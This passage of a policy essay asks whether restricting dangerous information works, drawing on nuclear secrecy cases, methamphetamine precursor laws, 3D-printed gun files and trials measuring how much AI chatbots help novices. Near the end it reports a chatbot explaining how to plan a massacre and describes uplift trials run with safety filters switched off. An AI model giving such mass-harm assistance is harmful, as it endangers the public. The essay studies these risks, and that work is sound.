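For three decades officials usually enforced this law by asking for voluntary compliance. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and they complied. The second request was arguably more useful because it concerned a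 way of making fissile material.

By then American policy had also loosened. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States began helping other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards to keep them from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Quist sees this as implicitly accepting the risk that some would make bombs anyway.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", the next state to build a nuclear bomb. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to find out whether such a country could design one without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment.

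Livermore began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and anything in the open literature, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression couldn't give them a hint. They needed security clearances because anything they invented was automatically Restricted Data.

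The laboratory expected the experiment to take a year, but it took three. In April 1967 the group staged a hypothetical test of the final design. Dobson and Selden toured government agencies to explain their work before anyone told them whether the bomb would have exploded. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who supervised them, eventually said it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the same size as the Hiroshima explosion.

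By 1967 at least, a few people with a good library could produce a credible design. That is strong evidence that secrecy about the basics could not stop a determined government from designing a bomb, but it doesn't show that anyone could have done it. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank thought not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos.

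Dobson and Selden also didn't have to make anything. The report estimated that a small country would have to spend about $60 million on facilities to produce the plutonium, and another $10 million a year on fuel and several hundred staff. Livermore's history also suggests some caution about paper designs. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet Dennis reports that its first two test bombs fizzled. One didn't knock over the tower that held it. Those designers were trying unfamiliar methods and materials, though, while Dobson and Selden had picked a type of bomb known to work.

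### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a journalist and activist with little training in physics, thought that nuclear secrecy kept citizens from debating nuclear policy. In 1978 and early 1979 he tried to work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. He had no security clearance, but he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who helped invent the bomb. He wrote up his conclusions for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

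On February 27, 1979, the Department of Energy received a copy of the article from the magazine's managing editor, who asked it to verify the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. On March 7, the magazine's lawyer said the magazine would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

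Warren accepted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) that the Constitution sets a heavy presumption against any prior restraint. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find Morland's facts. The government admitted that some were public, but said nobody had published the core of the article or put these ideas together. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, supported the government in a sworn statement. Warren thought it had taken skill to recognise which public facts mattered.

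He worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid "blind alleys" and get its bomb sooner, and he thought there were times in history "when time itself may be very important". He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled people. He could find no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

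Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but the mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On March 26 he offered to appoint five mediators, but the two sides did not agree to this, and he issued a preliminary injunction that day. As far as he knew, no American judge had stopped a publication in this way before.

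The comparison makes almost any restriction look reasonable, because the alternative is annihilation, but Warren did not estimate how much publishing the article would raise the chance of nuclear war. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. His own remarks about industry suggest another explanation, that few countries could afford to build one.

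The secret lasted about six more months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, pointing out published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. After one newspaper printed that letter and several others threatened to, the government dropped the case. An appeals court lifted the injunction before any higher court had decided whether it was constitutional, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

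### Why the lawsuit disclosed more than the article

To win an injunction, the government had to persuade a judge that the article was substantially right. In his published findings, Judge Warren described it as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything else in the open literature. He added that other public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the American one. If the government had kept quiet, as the Atomic Energy Commission used to do by replying "no comment," readers would have had an amateur's theory and no way to check it.

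That was valuable information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foreign weapons scientist has read ten rival theories about the American hydrogen bomb and considers them equally likely. A magazine article arguing for one of them might raise the scientist's estimate for that theory from 10% to 20%. If the American government then sues to suppress the article as a military secret, the estimate rises to nearly 100%, and the scientist can stop working on the other nine. Warren's findings therefore helped foreign scientists bypass blind alleys, which he had wanted to prevent.

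The case also encouraged people to collect information about hydrogen bombs, which MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* became "something of a libertarian cause". A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union searched the public shelves of the library at Los Alamos and found a detailed 1956 report on weapons development, declassified by mistake. By the late 1980s a coffee-table book discussed bomb design.

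There is less evidence of the consequences Warren feared. In the 47 years since, only India (1998) and North Korea (2017) have announced hydrogen bomb tests, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. The article or the lawsuit may have helped someone a little, but few countries built hydrogen bombs after the secret came out, which suggests that secrecy had not been holding many back.

### Whether the bomb could be forgotten

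In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers to argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. They concluded that if countries stopped designing the weapons and the last designers died without training successors, people would to some extent have to reinvent them.

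Their best historical evidence is that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the design would be easy once the plutonium was available. Less than three years after it was first planned, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

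Later designers had supercomputers and programs up to a million lines long, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still depended on judgement. They considered a prediction pretty good if a test came within 25% of it. Dennis estimates that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a useful weapons designer, and that the United States had about 50 people at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

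But these designers worked on advanced weapons, and a new nuclear state can settle for something cruder. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. A shortage of skill also tends to be temporary. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers' centrifuges kept failing until they traced the problem to the way technicians handled the parts. The mistake probably delayed them by some weeks.

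Carrigan also found that the feared exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to countries such as Libya and North Korea never happened. Successful nuclear states almost always used their own people, and often sent the first generation abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, partly because the United States wanted to spread peaceful nuclear knowledge. The United States kept weapons documents secret while its laboratories taught foreigners related skills in person.

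### The Khan network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them to help build its enrichment programme. Later he ran a network that sold designs, components and advice to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The theft from Urenco is a better argument for secrecy than any case involving bomb design, because the stolen documents concerned the production of fissile material, the most expensive part of the work. If Urenco had protected its drawings better, Pakistan might have needed several more years. But besides drawings, the network's customers wanted parts they couldn't make and help when the machines failed, and customs officers can intercept a part more easily than a copied file.

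Pakistan also reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis judges that this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, since its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon. Libya tried to buy nearly everything. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used a complete bomb factory, and points out that Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the skills. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without making a bomb.

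Control of centrifuge technology may have weakened even without smugglers. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He told MIT News that present policies would not have prevented those programmes. If he is right, controls on equipment are losing their effect, as controls on designs did earlier, and governments will have to pay more attention to why countries want the bomb.

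### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference on March 21, 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Real Time 1960s gives the rest of his forecast, which was 15 or 20 by 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964 and India tested one in 1974, while Israel is thought to have built its first in the late 1960s. Pakistan and North Korea followed, and South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

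It is unclear how much secrecy contributed to the difference, because other efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons were under way while American designs stayed classified. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he forecast what would happen "unless we are successful". Several treaties followed. The most important was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs.

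Some of the countries that knew the most never built a bomb, which suggests that ignorance was not the main obstacle. Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium for decades as partners in Urenco, and Japan has its own enrichment plant, but their governments decided not to build bombs. Iraq badly wanted one, but MacKenzie and Spinardi write that by the time of the 1991 Gulf War it had not produced enough fissile material for even a single bomb. It hadn't finished a design either, but a finished design would have been of little use without the material.

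Wellerstein similarly told D'Agostino that access to written information doesn't usually explain why countries that tried to get nuclear weapons succeeded or failed. He put more weight on politics, cost, treaties, allies, enemies and saboteurs. He thinks secrets have some value but are "probably much lower value than our system believes them to be". In the roundtable on his book, he also wrote that he finds the large-scale effects of secrecy hard to separate from those of other historical forces.

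He still understood why officials keep secrets that are probably worth little, since nobody can take back a released fact that turns out to help a hostile state. Even the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which campaigned against secrecy, censored itself on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, a decision it could reverse by publishing later.

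## Drugs and homemade firearms: what happens once instructions circulate

Thousands of Americans make methamphetamine in places like motel rooms or assemble pistols at home, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes an industry. With so many people involved, a rule that changes what they do may have a visible effect on hospital records or police counts, as the limit on painkiller packets did. Instructions for making both methamphetamine and pistols have circulated for years, so these cases also show what a government can still achieve by restricting ingredients and parts.

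### *PiHKAL* and the DEA

In 1991 the Californian chemist Alexander Shulgin and his wife Ann published *PiHKAL*, short for "Phenethylamines i Have Known And Loved". The first half is a lightly fictionalised story of their lives. The second describes how he made 179 compounds, most of them mind-altering, and what they felt like to take.

Shulgin had done work for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for years and had a DEA registration that allowed him to possess illegal drugs for research, according to MuckRock's *The DEA raided "the grandfather of ecstasy" over a "High Times" article*. Scientific American reports that he shared his most promising creations with Ann and a circle of ten friends.

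DEA agents inspected the couple's home on October 27, 1994, and found various drugs and some peyote plants. Shulgin was fined $25,000 and lost his registration. Reports at the time traced the visit to an interview about *PiHKAL* that the couple gave to *High Times*, in which the interviewer asked whether the DEA had responded to the book. Inquiries in 1986 and 1992 had found no misconduct. The 1992 inquiry concerned 600 doses of LSD that a DEA scientist had asked Shulgin to analyse.

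The raid may have been punishment for publishing. The newsletter of MAPS, an association that supports psychedelic research, called it puzzling that two previous inspections of the same laboratory and records had led to no criticism. But it also said the loss of the licence seemed "justifiable", given a long list of record-keeping failures.

Whatever the motive for the penalty, the US government never banned *PiHKAL*, and the Shulgins published a second volume in 1997. Britain did not ban the book either, but it has outlawed all the drugs the book describes.

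Richard Meyer, a DEA spokesman in San Francisco, called the Shulgins' books "pretty much cookbooks on how to make illegal drugs" and said agents had found copies in secret laboratories. But nobody seems to have counted how many drug makers were able to use the books and would have failed without them. A trained chemist could have found similar methods in journals, and someone without training might not have managed to follow the books.

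### The bill against teaching drug manufacture

Congress considered restricting the instructions themselves. In February 1999, Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri introduced *S. 486* (1999), a bill against methamphetamine laboratories. By November it included a section 205, printed in the Congressional Record's *Determined and Full Engagement Against the Threat of Methamphetamine (DEFEAT METH) Act* (1999). This section would have punished anyone who taught the manufacture of a controlled drug, or distributed information about it, intending that somebody use the information in a federal crime. It would also have punished anyone who gave the information to a particular person knowing that the person planned to use it that way. The maximum sentence would have been ten years.

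These offences closely resemble the ones in the bomb-making law of the same year, but that law requires an intended crime of violence, while section 205 would have applied to any federal crime. Federal drug law counts growing cannabis as manufacturing it, so a gardening writer who hoped readers would grow a plant at home could have faced prison.

The Senate approved the bill without opposition, according to an article from FEE, a free-market think tank, that called the bill's supporters "modern-day book burners". Civil liberties groups told House members in the ACLU's *Sign-on Letter to the House on the "Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999"* (2000) that several provisions violated the First Amendment, including an inadequately defined ban on "indirect" advertising of drugs. In June, Mother Jones (2000) wrote that the bill was "almost certain" to pass the House.

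On July 26, when the House Judiciary Committee met to consider its version, Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Bob Barr, a conservative Republican, proposed removing section 205. The committee agreed by 15 votes to 12, with five Republicans joining ten Democrats. That autumn, Congress passed a methamphetamine law that tightened the limits on selling ingredients but left out the ban on teaching.

The House Judiciary Committee still thought the instructions were dangerous. Its *Methamphetamine and Club Drug Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000* (2000) complained of "countless Internet web sites" that explained how to make the drug, and reported that seizures of methamphetamine laboratories had risen from 218 in 1993 to 7,316 in 1999. The web grew enormously in those years, so it may well have contributed. But the committee also noted that biker gangs had popularised the drug in the late 1970s and that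 makers could use legal, easily bought chemicals. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, and the DEA's methamphetamine arrests more than quadrupled over the same period. Congress dropped the proposed ban in section 205, so its effect could not be measured.

### The shortage of 1995

Researchers do have evidence about ingredients. Methamphetamine makers mostly relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also found in cold and allergy medicines. Producing either one takes a large industrial plant, so illegal makers had to divert it from legal suppliers. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted that supply.

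Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that after a policy that took no recipe out of circulation, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. They attribute these very large effects to the fact that a few distributors handled much of the supply.

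The effects were temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Producers had apparently found other sources. Property crime and violent crime showed no sign of a substantial fall, even while the drug was scarce.

The recovery makes the benefit smaller than the initial drop in admissions suggests. If admissions halved at once and then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months, the total saving would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, raised this problem about an earlier study, which had found that controls on ingredients in 1989, 1995 and 1997 each sharply reduced hospital admissions in western states. They thought a fair assessment, which nobody had done, should count the total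 harm avoided rather than the initial drop, and compare it with the cost to legitimate sellers and patients.

They also checked whether other statistics showed the same pattern. Around 1989, emergency room visits involving cocaine, heroin and cannabis fell along with those involving methamphetamine, so something else may have caused much of the decline. The evidence for 1995 was stronger. Methamphetamine visits fell by 31% nationally while visits for other drugs rose slightly, and the share of arrested men in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine dropped from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But the price series that Reuter and Caulkins used showed no increase in 1995. The tripling in price that Dobkin and Nicosia reported is therefore less certain than the fall in hospital visits, which appears in more than one data set.

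### Cold medicine and the move abroad

Restricting retail sales is more routine than a sudden crackdown on a few large distributors. From 2004 to 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine or ephedrine. Most limited how much a customer could buy, made shops keep the packets out of reach, and required buyers to show identification. A federal law then imposed similar rules nationwide.

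Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared what happened in a state after its law took effect with what happened over the same months in states that had not yet acted, so that they would not mistake a nationwide trend for an effect of the law. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Total American production fell by less, about 25%, because small laboratories declined the most.

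People seem to have kept taking methamphetamine as before. Dobkin and colleagues found no rise in its purity-adjusted price and no significant change in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients. Arrests didn't change either. Buyers most likely switched to supplies from elsewhere, and the DEA reported that imports from Mexico increased at about the time the laws took effect.

Later studies had similar findings. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule that made these medicines prescription-only. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably won't much affect use, because production may move out of state. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examined the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market. It found that controls on ingredients didn't clearly reduce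 poisonings, and that organised crime and foreign groups became more involved.

The American limits on decongestant sales did some good by closing home methamphetamine laboratories. These laboratories explode and catch fire, often with children inside, and the House Judiciary Committee reported that making one pound of the drug can leave about five pounds of toxic waste. Neighbours are safer when a laboratory closes, even if the person who ran it now buys from a dealer. But the limits would have done little about addiction, and people with blocked noses had to show identification to buy a decongestant.

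When one source of an ingredient disappears, drug makers need to know of another, so open discussion among them may have helped them recover in 1995. If so, restricting that knowledge could have prolonged the effect of the controls on materials. The move to Mexico casts doubt on this, because large criminal organisations can hire chemists and don't depend on websites written for amateurs. No study has separated the effects of knowledge and materials.

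### The Liberator

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, the company that later challenged New Jersey's law on gun files, released the files for its first complete gun, the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. The company counted about 100,000 downloads in two days. The State Department then told it to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them required an arms export licence. Other officials had once treated encryption software in much the same way.

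The company complied, but other people had already copied the files to file-sharing sites such as the Pirate Bay, so containment had failed within a week. Anyone who wanted the Liberator files could get them throughout the legal dispute, which went on for years. The Justice Department agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the company publish its designs, and a federal judge declared that agreement illegal the following year, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) recounts.

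Few people who downloaded the plastic pistol's files seem to have used them. In 2015, two years after the downloads, police in California reported recovering 26 "ghost guns", a category that covers every kind of privately made firearm without a serial number. A plastic pistol that fires one shot is a poor weapon, and an American criminal could usually get a better one illegally. Most people who downloaded the files were probably curious or making a political point, like the Beijing students who accepted a free way around the firewall but didn't read foreign news.

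The files did, however, give other designers something to improve on. The Gatalog, a group that publishes designs for printed guns, releases each design only after testers have tried it and the group's leaders have approved it. The California Attorney General's complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, quotes the group as wanting its finished files to "live forever" so that a stranger could use them successfully. The testers make the early mistakes and write down what they learn, which makes some of their tacit knowledge explicit. A leak that does little harm in its first two years may do more after a decade of such work. The complaint links a design that the Gatalog's predecessor released to the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

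### How many ghost guns came from a printer?

Ghost guns did become common after 2015, as these figures from the complaint show.

| Place and period | Number recovered | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2015 | 26 | Ghost guns of all kinds |
| California, 2021–25 | Over 11,000 a year on average | Ghost guns, plus machine-gun conversion devices in 2024 and 2025 |
| United States, 2017 | 1,629 | Suspected ghost guns |
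| United States, 2023 | 27,490 | Suspected ghost guns |

Such numbers are weaker evidence of what gun files have done than people often suggest. According to the same complaint, ghost guns historically came from kits or from partly finished frames, which buyers could complete with common hand tools. The frame is the part of a handgun that American law usually treats as the firearm itself. Companies sold these products without a background check, and for their customers, downloading a file would have been more trouble than buying a nearly finished product.

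Neither the state nor the national count separates kits from printed guns. The closest thing to a breakdown is from San Francisco, where police recovered hundreds of ghost guns from 2022 to 2025, about 40 of them with printed parts. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the printed share was no more than about one in five. These figures cover only one city, and officers may not always recognise a printed part, but they suggest that most of the rise came from kits sold as products rather than from instructions.

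The comparison with 2015 has other weaknesses. Police departments have become more aware of ghost guns, so they probably identify and report more of those they find. The number of guns recovered also doesn't measure injuries. Ghost guns made up 44% of the firearms recovered in San Francisco homicides in 2020, but some of the killers would otherwise have used another gun. California's homicide rate fell by 10.4% in 2024, while recoveries of homemade guns were still far above their 2015 level.

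### The federal rule on kits

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided to treat some kits and unfinished frames as firearms. Their sellers then needed a licence and had to add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. The rule restricted materials but not the instructions.

It is hard to tell how well the rule worked. Police recovered 27,490 suspected ghost guns in 2023, the first full year under the rule, but a gun found at a crime scene may have come from a kit bought years earlier. California's average for 2021–25 doesn't show the rule's effect either, because it mixes years before and after the rule and the state began counting conversion devices partway through. A useful test would need yearly figures on how and when each gun was made.

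The California Attorney General argues that stricter rules on gun kits have made printing guns more attractive. If so, the shift resembles what happened with methamphetamine, when users turned to imports after the home laboratories closed. Controlling kits would also have made gun files matter more than they did in 2015, when kit buyers had little reason to use them. But the total number of homemade guns could still have fallen, since some people who would have bought a kit won't buy a printer and learn to use it.

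In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two, but decided only that Congress had authorized the ATF to regulate at least some kits. In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that key parts of the rule were unconstitutional.

One of O'Connor's two main reasons was that he thought the rule left people guessing when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. It covers an unfinished part if somebody could "readily" complete it, and the ATF decides this by weighing eight factors, including time, expertise and expense. He also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms because it "contradicts the actual historical tradition of personal gunsmithing". The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but according to TechSpot, O'Connor found these too different because they were meant to prevent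 accidents, not to keep guns from dangerous people.

The ruling stops the government from enforcing those parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and present or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, but not against anyone else. Since the foundation accepts new members, the exception could become quite large. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* predicted an appeal and said the dispute might eventually return to the Supreme Court.

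### California against the Gatalog

California restricts the files as well as the parts. Since 2023 it has banned distributing gun-printing code to anyone without a manufacturing licence. In January 2026 it added an offence of facilitating unlawful gun-making, along with new rules on selling barrels. On February 6 the state and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, a related company called CTRLPew, and three men connected with them. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of distributing files to unlicensed Californians.

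According to the complaint, more than 150 designs for guns and banned accessories are free to download. State investigators made a pistol to show that the files work. The widely repeated figure of eight and a half hours covers about seven and a half hours of printing and one of assembly, but not the time needed to obtain a printer and the other parts. The man who assembled the gun followed the instructions supplied with the file, but he was a supervisor at the state's Bureau of Firearms, and a beginner might take much longer. Some beginners evidently try. In 2024 police in Santa Rosa arrested a 14-year-old on suspicion of making guns with a printer.

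California Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters about a man who was under a court order not to have guns and had allegedly threatened someone with a homemade one. When officers reminded him of the order, he replied, "Then I'll just build another one", according to Courthouse News' *California sues over ghost gun manufacture*. A background check would have stopped him at a gun shop, but a printable file or an unregulated kit lets him avoid the check. The state has good reason to worry about people like him, who gain much more from these files and kits than people who could pass the check.

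CTRLPew sued Bonta within days, on February 11, calling its guides, photographs and design files "expressive works", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs later widened the case, which is before a federal court in Florida. *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech*, from the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand, says that they now include a licensed gun manufacturer and two Florida residents who use the files. The plaintiffs accept that California may enforce its laws on making and owning guns within the state, but they object to its penalising what a Floridian posts from Florida.

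The plaintiffs also describe the files in some detail. They call them "digital sculptures", mention a design that mocks the governor of Pennsylvania, and point out that a person must make further choices in other software before a printer can use the files. They may be trying to avoid the problem in the New Jersey lawsuit, which failed because the complaint hadn't explained what the files communicated. The satire argument is stronger for some designs than for others. A joke about a governor is plainly expression, but a judge could protect it and still ask why the gun's working parts need the same protection.

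The California laws seem to have had some effect. Alexander Holladay, who runs CTRLPew, has stopped publishing new designs because he fears the penalties. This is a partial success for the state, since a design he never releases can't leak. But state investigators could still download the Gatalog's existing files in January 2026, three years after California's first ban, and other people have had plenty of time to copy them. The lawsuit also describes a burden on lawful users. One of the Florida plaintiffs says he can't get Holladay's reinforced grip to repair a gun he legally owns.

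### Printers that would block gun files

Some legislators are trying to make leaked gun files harder to use by regulating 3D printers. By August 2026 California's Assembly had passed a bill requiring printers to have software that blocks gun parts, and Tom's Hardware listed Colorado, New York and Washington among the other states using limits on printers to fight ghost guns. Some printer makers and file-sharing platforms already use AI to detect gun designs.

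The software would have to recognise gun parts by their shape, and many harmless objects have similar shapes. If people in a state printed ten million objects a year, 1,000 of them gun parts, a filter that caught 90% of the gun parts and stopped one in a thousand harmless objects would block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. These figures are made up, and a real filter could do better or worse. But because gun parts would be such a small share of what people print, even a fairly accurate filter would mostly stop innocent users.

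Small manufacturers and open-source printer projects might also struggle to pay for the software, as Tom's Hardware notes, while large companies could spread the expense over many machines. A rule for new printers would not cover those already in homes and workshops, so any benefit would come slowly. The rule would probably stop a teenager with a new printer and a passing interest in making a gun more often than a committed gun-maker, who could still look for an older machine, a kit or a stolen gun.

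## Whether an AI assistant gives more than a library does

Anyone with the right printer can use a printable gun file to skip much of the work of making a gun. An AI assistant usually produces only text, and it learned largely from text that people had already published. The leak argument is therefore easy to apply to AI. If the dangerous facts are already in libraries and on websites, a refusal merely sends the user to a search engine.

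Members of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria, reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, thinks a reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too.

The need for tacit knowledge may also limit a chatbot's usefulness as much as a book's. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios made a similar point by comparing viruses to complex machines.

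People who worry about AI can accept that the facts are public. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, say that dangerous information "clearly does" exist outside language models. They worry that a model can explain it step by step to someone without the education to understand the original sources. Such explanations have alarmed experts. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He "went cold" when it told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

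Unlike a shelf of books, an AI assistant can find the useful document among thousands, combine facts from different sources, explain them at the reader's level, and suggest what went wrong when something fails. Finding and combining facts can take a lot of work even when all of them are public. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, for example, spent three years designing a bomb from the open literature. Correcting mistakes is closer to teaching, and may replace some tacit knowledge. A covert group can also ask a chatbot for help when it can't safely consult an outside expert.

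A chatbot can be wrong, and a beginner may not notice. Experiments are the best way to find out how much a chatbot helps.

### Measuring marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other sources already open to them. In a trial, it is a subtraction:

marginal uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with ordinary sources

If the leak argument is right about AI, the answer should be close to zero.

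In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the success rate without it. This ratio is easier to compare across different tasks, but it can make a tiny risk look large. A rise from one success in a million to five in a million gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%. The ratio also becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a serious warning.

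Comparing an AI assistant with a library requires a control group that works without the assistant. In an early exercise described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, chatbots took less than an hour to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Many reports followed, but the exercise had no control group, so nobody knew what the same people would have found with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone, to show whether its users contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

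If the worry is about novices, the study participants should be novices. Relman could recognise a dangerous answer because he already knew the subject, but a beginner might be unable to tell it from a useless one. The tasks should also resemble the real work as closely as ethics allows, since a plan that looks convincing on paper may fail in the laboratory.

Trials need many participants because most novices fail at hard tasks. If 5% succeeded with ordinary sources and 10% with a model, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Early trials were far smaller. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023, and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January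 2024, had 100 participants and found small gains that were also not statistically significant. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

A small trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who claim a model is safe to show that its effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

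Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with the safeguards off measures what the model could contribute if someone got round them, while a trial with them on measures what the public gets. The difference between the two results is the effect of the safeguards, which have no uplift to remove if the unrestricted model gives none. If novices succeed 5% of the time with ordinary sources, 12% with an unrestricted model and 7% with a restricted one (invented figures), the unrestricted model's uplift is seven percentage points and the safeguards remove five of them.

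### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind that involved physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

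The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

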